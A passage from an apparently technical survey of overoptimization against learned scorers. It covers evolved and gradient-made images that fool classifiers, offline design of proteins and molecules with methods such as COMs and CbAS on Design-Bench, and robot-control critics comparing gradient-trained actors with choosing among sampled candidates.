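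The evolutionary algorithm used two ways of describing an image. In the direct version, every pixel mutates separately, starting from random noise. In the indirect version, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, so one mutation can alter the whole picture, and symmetry and repetition come easily. For comparison, gradient ascent adjusted the pixels, starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise. The target was AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier.

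| Method | Length of search | AlexNet's confidence in the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution, separate pixels | 20,000 generations | median 21.59%; at least 99% for 45 classes |
| Evolution, computed patterns | 5,000 generations | median 88.11% |
| Gradient ascent on pixels | until the confidence target was met | 99.99% |

People could not recognize most of the images, though some made sense once a viewer knew the label. A "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background but no ball. Gradient ascent was set to stop at 99.99%, so that figure is not an average and is weak evidence of how far ahead the gradient was. But gradient ascent and the first version of evolution both worked on separate pixels, and evolution failed on most classes. On MNIST, by contrast, where images have only 784 pixels, the same kind of evolution reached a median of 99.99% within 200 generations.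 The number of dimensions probably explains part of the difference, but MNIST also has far fewer classes and less training data.

Switching to computed patterns closed much of the gap without any gradient. The same encoding had yielded pictures that both people and AlexNet could identify on PicBreeder, a website where people chose which images would reproduce. When selection was based on AlexNet's scores instead, evolution mostly produced unrecognizable images with high scores. Neither search used a gradient, so the difference came from the scorer's errors.

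The networks shared many errors. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved against GoogLeNet, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among a thousand classes. Retraining on ImageNet with 9,000 evolved images as an extra class lowered median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images into the new class, so it had partly learned to recognize the encoding. On MNIST, fifteen rounds of retraining gave no protection.

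According to Nguyen and colleagues, this happens because a classifier learns only to tell its classes apart. Its boundaries divide up the entire space of possible images, including vast areas without training examples, and an image far inside one class's region gets a high score no matter how little it resembles a photograph. They did not measure how recognizable the images from each method were at equal confidence, so the experiment shows that both kinds of search severely exploit the classifier, but not which does so more at a given score.

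### Where the search starts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how widely these confidently labeled images spread. They started gradient ascent from random noise and stopped when the network gave the target class more than 90%. They then computed

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the resulting images along their principal directions. The result is roughly the number of directions in which the images vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a single class it was about 10.

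Salvatore and colleagues' experiment shows that gradient ascent can reach a confident "cat" from noise images scattered all over image space. Photographs occupy so little of that space that a search starting from noise is unlikely to end at one. The researchers conclude that each class fills nearly all of image space. If they mean volume, this goes too far, because there are ten classes and no two can both have over 90% for the same image. Some of the spread in the final images also comes from the random starting points.

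The same happened with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a short description, and noise about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues used gradient ascent to raise the scores of noise images above 0.6, even when the text was gibberish. Picking the best of many photographs would probably have given a much lower score, but the result would still have been a photograph.

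Gradient ascent on a classifier can also produce recognizable images. When Nguyen and colleagues penalized extreme pixel values, their images became more recognizable, and the classifier's confidence fell only slightly. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) produced pictures in a wide range of subjects and styles by optimizing against three CLIP models at once, without a trained generator. It also used prompts to steer the images away from known faults, such as stray text.

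### Classifiers trained to resist gradient attacks

Adversarial training has improved since 2014. Developers now typically attack each batch of training images with PGD and train the network to classify the altered images correctly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks the trained networks with AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as a widely accepted combination of four attacks.

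The ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from the leaderboard were 43.21% to 70.69% accurate under attack when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. An ordinary network in Salvatore and colleagues' study was 94.78% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under such an attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong ImageNet classifiers. The best was right on 79.7% of clean images and 62.3% of attacked ones when each pixel could change by up to 4/255, or four grey levels. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a change of one grey level on GoogLeNet. The accuracies under attack are upper limits, because a stronger attack might find more errors.

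The gradients of such classifiers have also become more meaningful to people. Good accuracy alone does not ensure this. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. Adversarial training constrains the gradients because the attack that produces the training images depends on them. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of adversarially trained face classifiers trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

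*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses a robust classifier's gradient to guide images toward a class, because the resulting changes should look right to people. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on robust networks because their gradients tend to follow the directions in which real images vary. Following a robust scorer's gradient may improve what people care about over a longer distance than following a non-robust one's.

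The improvement has limits. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the more robust networks had narrower sets of confidently labeled images. Even the most robust networks confidently labeled a far wider range of images than people would, and only images from their narrowest classes began to resemble the right object.

### Evolution inside a generator

Reznik and colleagues tested robust classifiers with a search that used no gradients and stayed close to natural images. Instead of evolving pixels, they evolved the inputs to BigGAN, a network trained to turn random numbers into ImageNet-like pictures. The search adjusted 130 numbers, of which 128 were BigGAN's noise input and two set the mixture of a pair of classes. They kept the length of the noise input roughly within the range used in BigGAN's training.

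Each run searched for an image that two classifiers labeled differently, for instance one as "lion" and the other as "race car". Each generation had 22 candidates, and a run lasted at most 500 generations, or about 11,000 images. Reznik and colleagues selected 1,008 images from these runs and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

People mostly agreed with one another. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each of the four classifiers matched people's choices on about half of its own images. The average had to be near 50% because the two classifiers gave opposite answers to every image, so each person agreed with exactly one of them. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between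 participants.

In earlier experiments, Golan and colleagues had followed gradients in pixel space to make images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and people often could not recognize the results. Reznik and colleagues instead searched a generator's outputs without gradients, and their images were recognizable. The change of search space is the more likely reason, since Nguyen and colleagues had evolved pixels, also without gradients, and produced unrecognizable images. Staying near the generator's usual outputs kept the images meaningful, but the search still found some that were confidently misclassified.

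These studies compare gradient ascent with random noise and with evolution, but none simply picks the best of n photographs. Evolution differs from best-of-n because it can modify the highest-scoring images from earlier rounds. On image classifiers, the gradient's clear advantage is that it finds errors closer to the starting image and with fewer queries. Searching without the gradient is slower, but repeated mutation can still produce images outside the data distribution that get high but meaningless scores.

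## Designing molecules, proteins and hardware from a fixed dataset

Someone has to make and measure a new protein or superconductor to find out whether it works, whereas anyone can see that a search against an image classifier has gone wrong by looking at the image. In offline model-based optimization, engineers start with a fixed dataset of measured designs and must propose better ones without taking new measurements during the search. They usually fit a predictor to the data and look for the design it rates highest. The predicted value is the proxy score, and the measured value is the gold score.

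Such a search can find designs better than any in the data. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a design whose value is the sum of contributions from separate parts. The data may include the best version of every part but never all of them in one design. The search can still find that combination if the predictor has learned what each part contributes.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) distinguishes methods that optimize a fitted predictor from methods that train a generative model to produce promising designs. Gradient ascent is still the most common way to optimize a predictor, according to *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026).

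### Why plain ascent leaves the data

Plain gradient ascent moves the design x along the gradient of the learned scorer f̂, ∂f̂/∂x. In *Design-Bench*, the search starts from the 128 best designs in the dataset and takes 200 steps from each. For DNA and other sequences of letters, the search changes the log-probability of each letter at each position.

Workable designs often occupy a thin region of the design space. The data constrain the predictor inside that region, but not in the directions that lead out of it. The gradient also has components in those directions, so gradient ascent leaves the region wherever that raises the predicted value. For example, one of the benchmark's tasks describes a superconductor by the number of atoms of each of 86 elements, and the update rule allows those numbers to become negative. Gradient ascent also moves toward designs whose value the predictor overestimates,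 much as a search for adversarial examples does.

The best designs usually lie in the tail of the data or beyond it, so a search that stays very close to the data can miss them. Engineers also can't easily choose when to stop, because they get no new measurements during the search.

### Training the predictor against its own ascent

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, keep gradient ascent as the search and change how they train the predictor. Their method, COMs, works as follows:

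1. Take a design x₀ and its measured value y from the dataset.
2. Run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current predictor from x₀, and call the endpoint x_T.
3. Adjust the predictor's weights to reduce ½(f̂(x₀) − y)² + α(f̂(x_T) − f̂(x₀)), averaged over a batch of designs.
4. Repeat with new designs. The endpoints change as the predictor does.

The squared term is the ordinary regression loss. The α term lowers the prediction where ascent ended and raises it at the measured design, because lowering alone would also make predictions too low for ordinary designs.

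The effect is easy to calculate if the predictor can set the value of every design independently. Let p(x) be the share of the data at design x, and μ(x) the share of ascents that end there. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

f̂(x) = y(x) − α(μ(x)/p(x) − 1).

If ascent ends at a design three times as often as the design appears in the data, its predicted value falls by 2α. If ascent never ends there, the value rises by α. For a design that is absent from the data, the formula sets no lower limit on the predicted value, so the drop depends on α and on how the network generalizes.

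The training procedure adjusts α automatically to keep the average prediction at the endpoints from exceeding the average on the data by more than τ, which is 0.5 standard deviations for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones. The final search starts from the best design in the data and takes 50 steps, the same number as in training, so it should stay where training has lowered the predictor's overestimates.

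Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the average prediction at the endpoints is no higher than the average true value there. The proof assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that the true values vary smoothly. The guarantee holds only on average, so the predictor may still overrate individual designs.

In their experiments, plain ascent reached good designs with the right number of steps, but more steps soon made the designs worse. The designs from COMs stayed good for much longer. Within the range they tried, a larger τ made the search more stable, which fits poorly with their explanation because a larger τ constrains the predictor less.

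### Sampling from a model of the data

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, use the predictor without differentiating it. They first train a generative model p₀ on the known designs, which serves as the reference model. They then aim for the distribution

p(x | S) = p₀(x) · P(S | x) / P(S),

where S is the event that the design's value exceeds some high target. The predictor supplies P(S | x), since it gives each design a mean and an uncertainty rather than a single number.

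Drawing from p₀ and keeping the successes would work in principle, but S may be so rare that no draw achieves it. The method, CbAS, therefore approaches S in stages. A second generative model q starts as a copy of p₀. In each round, the method draws designs from q, typically 100, and sets a threshold γ at a high percentile of their predicted values. It gives each design the weight

w(x) = [p₀(x) / q(x)] · P(value ≥ γ | x)

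and retrains q on the weighted designs. The threshold rises from round to round as q improves.

The ratio p₀/q distinguishes CbAS from the repeated best-of-n selection in the worked model. If q produces a design twenty times as often as p₀ does, the ratio divides that design's weight by twenty. So the target remains a reweighting of the original p₀ however many rounds the method runs. Without the ratio, each round would build on the distortions of the previous one.

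This protection weakens as the target becomes more extreme. Suppose a patch of worthless designs has a total probability of one in a million under p₀, and the predictor gives each of them a probability of 1 of meeting the target. If it gives every sound design only a one-in-a-billion chance, about 99.9% of p(x | S) lies in the patch.

Brookes and colleagues tested CbAS on maximizing the fluorescence of green fluorescent protein. They computed the gold score with a Gaussian process, a statistical regression model, fitted to measurements of about 34,000 proteins. They trained the predictors on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth, and every predictor was badly biased on brighter ones. Each method could draw 10,000 samples or take 10,000 gradient steps.

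Of the methods compared, CbAS found the brightest proteins by the Gaussian process's estimate. Three others also used samples instead of gradients but had no term that held them to p₀. One weighted samples by an exponential of the predicted value, another kept only samples above a rising threshold, and the third was CbAS without the ratio. In all three, the predicted fluorescence kept climbing while the designs moved into regions where the predictor was unreliable. Selection therefore led to overoptimization even without the scorer's gradient. The three gradient methods searched the inputs of a generative model rather than changing the protein sequence directly, so plain gradient ascent was not tested.

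Two of the three researchers had taken a different view in *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018), which introduced the version without the ratio. They argued that tying the search to a model of known designs could restrict it unnecessarily. That is a drawback when the predictor is accurate far from its training data, but in the 2019 test the predictor was not accurate there.

### Scores on Design-Bench

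*Design-Bench* compares these methods on eight tasks. In TF Bind 8 and TF Bind 10, the methods design short DNA sequences to bind a particular protein, and the designs are evaluated using a table of laboratory measurements for every possible sequence. Two other tasks use a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the critical temperatures of superconductors and the activity of molecules from ChEMBL, a drug database. In NAS, the methods design an image classifier's architecture, which is then trained and tested. The remaining three tasks test robots only in a physics simulator. In Ant and D'Kitty, the methods choose the size, orientation and position of a four-legged robot's limbs, and in Hopper they choose the 5,126 weights of a robot's controller.

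Scores are scaled so that 0 is the lowest value in the full dataset, including values hidden from the methods, and 1 is the highest. Each method produced 128 designs, and its score is that of the best one, averaged over eight runs. The ± values in the table are standard deviations. CMA-ES is an evolution strategy that repeatedly fits a normal distribution to the samples with the highest predictions, and REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method. Both used learned predictors to search for designs without differentiating the predictors.

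| Task | Best in training data | Plain ascent | COMs | CbAS | CMA-ES | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 ± 0.025 | 0.973 ± 0.016 | 0.927 ± 0.051 | 0.953 ± 0.022 | 0.948 ± 0.028 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 ± 0.039 | 0.730 ± 0.136 | 0.651 ± 0.060 | 0.670 ± 0.023 | 0.663 ± 0.034 |
| ChEMBL | 0.605 | 0.307 ± 0.308 | 0.633 ± 0.000 | 0.473 ± 0.264 | 0.085 ± 0.225 | 0.164 ± 0.285 |
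| NAS | 0.436 | 0.433 ± 0.000 | 0.459 ± 0.139 | 0.683 ± 0.079 | 0.985 ± 0.079 | −1.895 ± 0.000 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 ± 0.024 | 0.439 ± 0.033 | 0.503 ± 0.069 | 0.465 ± 0.024 | 0.481 ± 0.013 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 ± 0.023 | 0.944 ± 0.016 | 0.876 ± 0.031 | 1.214 ± 0.732 | 0.266 ± 0.032 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 ± 0.022 | 0.949 ± 0.015 | 0.892 ± 0.008 | 0.724 ± 0.001 | 0.562 ± 0.196 |
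| Hopper | 1.0 | 1.035 ± 0.482 | 2.056 ± 0.314 | 0.141 ± 0.012 | 0.604 ± 0.215 | −0.020 ± 0.067 |

Some of these scores are inconsistent and should be treated with caution. For ChEMBL, the benchmark's raw and normalized scores rank the methods in different orders, although a linear rescaling should preserve the order. The COMs score on TF Bind 10 has the same problem. The benchmark also tested model inversion networks (MINs), which learn to generate a design for a requested value. Three of their normalized scores are identical to another method's, although the raw scores differ.

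COMs beat the best training design on every task. Plain ascent clearly beat it on TF Bind 8, TF Bind 10 and Superconductor, but did much worse than the training data on Ant. Part of the difference may come from search length, since plain ascent took 200 steps and COMs took 50.

Trabucco and colleagues had earlier compared the same methods on seven tasks. Five were among the eight above (TF Bind 8, Superconductor, Ant, D'Kitty and Hopper), and the other two were GFP (fluorescent proteins) and UTR (DNA sequences that affect how much protein a cell makes). The average scores were 0.985 for COMs, 0.750 for plain ascent, 0.745 for MINs, 0.699 for CbAS, 0.674 for CMA-ES and 0.541 for REINFORCE. Hopper strongly affects these averages because its scores can go far above 1. Without it, COMs average 0.81, MINs 0.80, CbAS 0.79 and plain ascent 0.70.

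Judging a method by the best of its 128 designs also hides how many were bad. On Hopper, plain ascent's best design scored 1.035 on average, but its median design scored 0.092, against 0.375 for COMs. On Ant, the medians were 0.134 for plain ascent and 0.519 for COMs, while CMA-ES, which had the highest best score, had a median of −0.045. The median matters more to an engineer who can build only one design. More cautious methods don't always have higher medians, however. On Superconductor, the median was 0.476 for plain ascent, 0.386 for COMs and 0.111 for CbAS.

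### What normalization changed

Trabucco and colleagues found that plain gradient ascent, which had done poorly in earlier papers, did reasonably well on most of the benchmark's tasks once they normalized the values, and the coordinates of continuous designs, to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They also scaled the step size with the square root of the number of coordinates. By their count, plain ascent was then competitive with generative-model methods on four of the eight tasks. On Hopper, the same procedure did 1.4 times worse without normalization.

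Rescaling matters because the direction of steepest ascent depends on the units. If coordinate i has standard deviation σᵢ in the data, a step of size η in the rescaled space changes the original coordinate by

η · σᵢ² · ∂f̂/∂xᵢ.

If two coordinates have the same slope but one has a tenth of the other's spread, it moves only a hundredth as far. Normalization therefore makes ascent favour directions in which the data vary more, where the predictor has more evidence. But it scales each coordinate separately, so ascent can still reach unusual combinations of values that are each ordinary.

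These results are evidence against the claim that following the scorer's gradient always exploits a predictor more than other methods. Excluding ChEMBL, plain ascent scored higher than REINFORCE on six of seven tasks and higher than CMA-ES on four. On GFP, plain ascent and nearly every other method scored 0.864, while CMA-ES scored 0.054.

However, the benchmark reports only gold scores, so it does not show how much each method gained at an equal predicted value, and it has no plain best-of-n baseline. Some of plain ascent's better results also come from tasks where it is hard to score badly. On TF Bind 8, every sequence is a valid design and half of them are in the training data. The random forest that scores superconductors averages measured temperatures, so even an impossible formula gets a temperature within the range of real ones. It is easier to score badly on the two robot-body tasks,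 which use a simulator, and plain ascent fell below the best training design on both.

Maximizing the lowest prediction from an ensemble of five networks raised gradient ascent's score from 0.293 to 0.479 on Ant and from 1.035 to 1.391 on Hopper. The ensemble makes ascent safer because ascent can fully exploit an error only if all five networks share it.

### Recent comparisons with learned judges

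More recent work often starts from a diffusion model that generates DNA, proteins or molecules in several rounds. *Reward-Guided Discrete Diffusion via Clean-Sample Markov Chain for Molecule and Biological Sequence Design* (2026) compares best-of-n with other ways of steering such models, with the same number of calls to the diffusion model for each. Best-of-n did worse when the target was the number of rings in a molecule or the activity of a DNA sequence in HepG2, a line of liver cells. The original model rarely produced high-reward samples for either task, so best-of-n had few good candidates to choose from. A program can count rings exactly, so errors in a learned scorer don't explain the shortfall on that task.

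*Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) uses the scorer's gradient to adjust the model's choices as it generates a protein. One learned predictor of protein stability guided the search and another judged the result. Both came from the same family of networks and were trained on laboratory measurements of about 1.8 million protein variants. A further check tested whether the sequences suited the intended structure. The paper reports strong results for its method and describes DRAKES, which fine-tunes the generator under a KL constraint, as prone to reward hacking unless the constraint is tuned carefully.

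Reinforcement learning can overoptimize these predictors too. In the DNA experiments of *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025), two reinforcement-learning methods, DDPO (a policy-gradient method) and VIDD, reached high predicted activity, but their sequences became less diverse and did worse on a separate test related to how accessible the DNA is in cells. The paper interprets this as overoptimization. It used separate predictors for optimization and evaluation, trained on different parts of the data, but both started from the same pretrained network, Enformer.

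*Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* (2025) also evaluated its designs with a held-out predictor, and reported 12.3% higher predicted activity than DRAKES. These DNA predictors were trained on laboratory measurements, but the reported gain is in predicted rather than measured activity. A held-out predictor can reveal errors specific to the predictor that guided the search, but is less likely to reveal errors that both share. Nguyen and colleagues' image experiments found many shared errors even between classifiers with different architectures.

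## Robot-control critics: a gradient-trained actor against choosing among candidates

A robot controller chooses many actions during a task. The scorer is a critic Q(s, a), a network that predicts the total future reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. This prediction is the proxy score, and the gold score is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task, usually measured in a simulator. Unlike the design predictors in the previous section, which learned from measured values, a critic learns mostly from its own predictions for later states, so an error in one prediction can spread to others.

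### How a critic learns from itself

The training data consist of transitions: a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r and the next state s′. For each transition, the critic's target is

y = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)),

where π is the actor, which maps a state to an action, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Training reduces (Q(s, a) − y)². If the transition ends the task, the target is just r. DDPG, the algorithm that Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, analyse, trains its critic this way.

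Suppose the robot's reward is 0 on the step that succeeds and −1 on every step before it, with γ = 0.99. The last action is worth 0, the one before it −1, and the one before that −1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.99. The critic learns these values backward from the last step, one step at a time, and it can combine the first half of one recorded attempt with the second half of another.

The critic's errors also spread to earlier steps. Suppose a state offers eight actions of equal true value, and the critic's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring action is then overrated by 1.42 on average. If the actor picks it, the target one step earlier is too high by 1.41, which is 1.42 times the discount factor of 0.99. The critic learns this target, and picking the highest of eight actions there adds another 1.42. Ten steps back, the targets are too high by about 13.5.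 Any rule that maximizes over the critic's errors can cause this overestimation, even if it doesn't use a gradient.

A gradient-trained actor can worsen the critic's overestimation because it can output actions that sampling would not have produced. In offline reinforcement learning, where the dataset is fixed, some of those actions appear in no recorded transition. Their scores are still used to compute targets for earlier actions, but there are no targets to correct those scores. Generalization adds to the problem. Matheron and colleagues note that raising one action's score can also raise the scores of others, so the highest score can grow even in a task with no reward.

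Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids scoring the actor's choices during training. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes IQL as fitting a second network V(s) to the scores of recorded actions and using r + γV(s′) as the target for the critic Q. The loss for V is |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s). With τ = 0.9, the loss is nine times as large when V is too low as when it is too high by the same amount, so V settles near the top of the scores of recorded actions.

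### Climbing the critic or choosing among candidates

DDPG trains its actor with the deterministic policy gradient. If ψ are the actor's weights, the update is

ψ ← ψ + α · Σ (∂π(s)/∂ψ)ᵀ · ∇ₐQ(s, a), evaluated at a = π(s),

summed over a batch of states. Despite its name, this rule differentiates the scorer, which the policy gradients used on language models do not. It is the pathwise update from the start, with the critic as scorer and the state in place of the question.

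The rival method trains a model only to imitate recorded actions (behaviour cloning). At each decision, the robot samples n candidate actions from the clone and executes the one with the highest critic score. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to methods such as EMaQ and IDQL. Recent clones are often flow models, which turn random noise into an action by moving it along a learned velocity field, typically in ten steps.

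Each executed action comes from the clone, but this constrains whole attempts only loosely. Best-of-8 moves the distribution of a single action by 1.20 nats, and the KL of successive decisions adds up, so after 100 decisions the distribution of whole attempts may have moved by 120 nats. The robot can therefore reach states that the recorded attempts practically never reached, even if each action along the way was fairly ordinary.

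Gradient methods usually add an anchor to keep the actor near the clone. In Flow Q-learning (FQL), which Park, Li and Levine introduced in 2025, a one-step actor μ turns a state and some noise into an action. Its loss is

α · |μ − a₀|² − Q(s, μ),

where a₀ is the action that the clone's flow produces from the same noise and α now stands for the strength of the anchor. The loss is stationary where μ − a₀ = ∇ₐQ/(2α). If the critic's slope is 10 and actions range from −1 to 1, an α of 100 lets the actor move 0.05 from the clone's action. An α of 1 would let it move 5, far beyond the permitted range.

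### The same critic design used both ways

Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026) report the closest like-for-like test in *Generative Value Classifier*. Their critic estimates how likely an action would be under each of several possible returns (discounted sums of future reward). Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a distribution over returns for the action, and Q is its mean. They normally use the critic to choose among eight candidates. In an appendix, they instead use its gradient to train an FQL-style actor, trying between four and ten anchor strengths per task.

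On Square, where a simulated arm fits a square nut onto a peg, best-of-8 reached 96% success after 500,000 steps of practice, while the gradient-trained actors were at 78% to 90%. The best of those actors also reached 96% by a million steps. On Tool Hang, where the arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench from it, best-of-8 reached 91%, while the gradient-trained actors stayed near zero at all ten anchor strengths from 0 to 1,000. On puzzle-4x4, a logic puzzle for a robot arm, both methods learned from a fixed dataset. The gradient-trained actors peaked at about 30% after roughly 400,000 updates and then declined, while best-of-8 kept improving to 40%.

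Swerdlow and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that selection executes only actions that the clone sampled, while following ∇ₐQ carries a greater risk of instability. The gradient-trained actor made progress only with anchor strengths in the hundreds or above. But they did not rescale Q, so the useful anchor strength depends on the size of the rewards.

The two procedures used the same critic design, but each trained its own critic in a separate run, where the way of choosing actions also affects the critic's targets and, on the two practice tasks, the new data. The appendix doesn't give the number of seeds (independent training runs) for this comparison, though the other ablations used eight. The critic's settings also came from the experiments with selection. Its score depends on a likelihood estimated by adding noise to the action and measuring how well a network predicts the way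 back to the original action. Such a score may rank actions well but have a poor gradient.

In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a different critic. They used eight environments from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks with fixed datasets. Each figure in the table is an average over five tasks.

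| Environment | Gradient-trained actor, success in % | Choosing among candidates, success in % |
|---|---|---|
| cube-double | 52 ± 9 | 72 ± 6 |
| cube-triple | 10 ± 4 | 5 ± 4 |
| puzzle-3x3 | 32 ± 3 | 30 ± 4 |
| puzzle-4x4 | 17 ± 2 | 47 ± 10 |
| scene | 56 ± 1 | 59 ± 1 |
| antmaze-giant | 22 ± 11 | 25 ± 4 |
| humanoidmaze-large | 17 ± 3 | 19 ± 4 |
| antsoccer-arena | 44 ± 3 | 61 ± 2 |

Selection is ahead on six of the eight, but by a wide margin only on cube-double, puzzle-4x4 and antsoccer-arena. The gradient-trained actor was also at a disadvantage because it followed a simplified student critic trained to imitate the full one, which exposed it to the student's errors as well as the full critic's.

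Lin and colleagues made a third comparison, using a critic based on the triangle inequality (if the robot can get from A to B and from B to C, it can get from A to C). A gradient-trained actor averaged 51% over six OGBench environments, and selection averaged 57%. The two methods were level on two environments, and selection led by 3 to 7 points on three others and by 19 points on puzzle-4x4.

The smaller leads may not mean much. Lin and colleagues chose the number of candidates separately for each task by average success over five seeds, which favours selection. Their results are also noisy. On one maze task, the best number of candidates was one for two critics. A critic has no influence when there is only one candidate, so both entries should match the clone's 24%, but one is 11% and the other 27%.

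### More candidates and more errors

To check that the gains came from the critic's ranking, Lin and colleagues drew 32 candidates on cube-double and executed one at random. Success was 6.7%, about the same as the clone's 7.2% with a single sample. They then used the critic to choose among the candidates and varied n. The last column gives results for candidates drawn from an actor trained with the critic instead of from the clone.

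| Candidates | Cube-double, IQL critic | Cube-double, triangle-inequality critic | Puzzle-4x4, IQL critic, clone's candidates | Puzzle-4x4, IQL critic, trained actor's candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 19.5% | 32.0% | 63.6% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 26.1% | 64.4% | 71.6% |
| 8 | 69.3% | 18.7% | 75.6% | 64.9% |
| 16 | 68.8% | 11.7% | 78.2% | 68.9% |
| 32 | 62.4% | 11.2% | 76.4% | 66.2% |

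Choosing between just two actions raised success on cube-double from 5% to 69%. This choice shifts a single decision by only 0.19 nats, but the effect accumulates over an attempt.

On cube-double, success fell again beyond four candidates. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to a growing number of unusual candidates that the critic overrates. At a given state, the highest critic score among the candidates can only rise with n, so this looks like overoptimization by selection alone, starting at a very small n. In the 30 tasks they tested with the IQL critic, the best n was 32 on only two and 1 on four, so the critic's ranking didn't help at all on those four.

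The trained actor was the better source of candidates when there were few, because its proposals were already good, but the clone was better with eight or more. Lin and colleagues suggest that training against the critic had built the critic's errors into the actor's proposals, so drawing more of them helped less. They do not say whether they trained this actor with the critic's gradient or only its values.

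They also directly measured how far training against a critic moves an actor. On a ball-playing task, they compared three diffusion models, which generate actions from noise much as flow models do. One imitated the data, one gave more weight to recorded actions that the critic rated highly, and one followed the critic's gradient while also imitating the data. They marked out the region that should contain 95% of the imitator's actions. Of the imitator's actions, 6.8% fell outside it, compared with 31.3% for the model trained on weighted actions and 16.8% for the gradient-trained model.

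In this test, the method that used only the critic's values drifted further from the imitator than the one that used its gradient, so an actor can move well away from the imitator without the critic's gradient. The test doesn't show that gradients cause less drift in general, because the strengths of the two methods were not matched and drift was measured in a two-dimensional projection of the actions.

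### Where anchored gradient actors do better

Li and Levine (2026) take the opposite view in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, writing that methods which discard the gradient learn less efficiently and often do worse. They cite *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) and the FQL paper, both by Park and colleagues. However, their claim concerns methods that train an actor on the critic's values. They treat choosing among candidates separately and say that it often reliably improves a policy but requires more computation.

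In Swerdlow and colleagues' results, gradient-trained actors sometimes clearly beat selection. The table shows success on six OGBench tasks after offline training and again after a million more steps of practice. FQL follows an ordinary critic's gradient with an anchor. The other two methods choose among a clone's candidates, one with an ordinary critic and one with an IQL critic.

| Task | FQL, success in % | Selection, ordinary critic | Selection, IQL critic |
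|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-large | 87 → 100 | 66 → 99 | 11 → 3 |
| humanoidmaze-medium | 12 → 22 | 32 → 89 | 56 → 82 |
| cube-double | 40 → 92 | 79 → 90 | 12 → 41 |
| cube-triple | 4 → 83 | 21 → 90 | 2 → 7 |
| puzzle-4x4 | 8 → 38 | 24 → 68 | 23 → 19 |
| scene | 82 → 100 | 51 → 97 | 0 → 60 |

After offline training, FQL beat both selection methods by at least 21 points on antmaze-large and 31 on scene. It beat selection with the IQL critic on four of the six tasks offline and on five after practice. Selection with the ordinary critic had a higher average than FQL both before and after practice, but someone who tested only the IQL version would conclude that gradients work better. The two selection methods differed by up to 67 points offline (on cube-double), so how the critic is trained can matter as much as how it is used.

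The anchored gradient's advantage should be greatest when good actions are rare among the clone's samples. On the RoboMimic arm tasks, which include Square and Tool Hang, the robot executes five actions at a time. If each action has seven numbers, a candidate has 35. Suppose a candidate is good only if all 35 numbers fall in the upper half of their usual ranges, and each does so independently. Only about one sample in 34 billion would qualify, so choosing among eight would practically never find one. If the critic's slope is useful, it gives a direction for changing all 35 numbers at once. Zhou and colleagues also note that selection can require a prohibitive amount of computation when actions have many dimensions.

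Decision time was not an obstacle in Lin and colleagues' tests. They generated the candidates in parallel, and the median time per decision stayed below 0.53 milliseconds for every number of candidates they tried, compared with 0.31 milliseconds for a single sample from the clone. Larger policies and actions with more dimensions would make it harder to keep decisions this fast.

### An actor stuck on a flat critic

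An actor can also fail because the critic's gradient doesn't point toward better actions. Matheron and colleagues studied this with a one-dimensional task. The robot starts at position 0, can move up to 0.1 left or right at each step, and earns a reward of 1 as soon as its position becomes negative, so any step left from the start solves the task.

DDPG still failed in about 1% of runs, even though the robot took a random action a tenth of the time and so kept finding the reward. The failures developed as follows:

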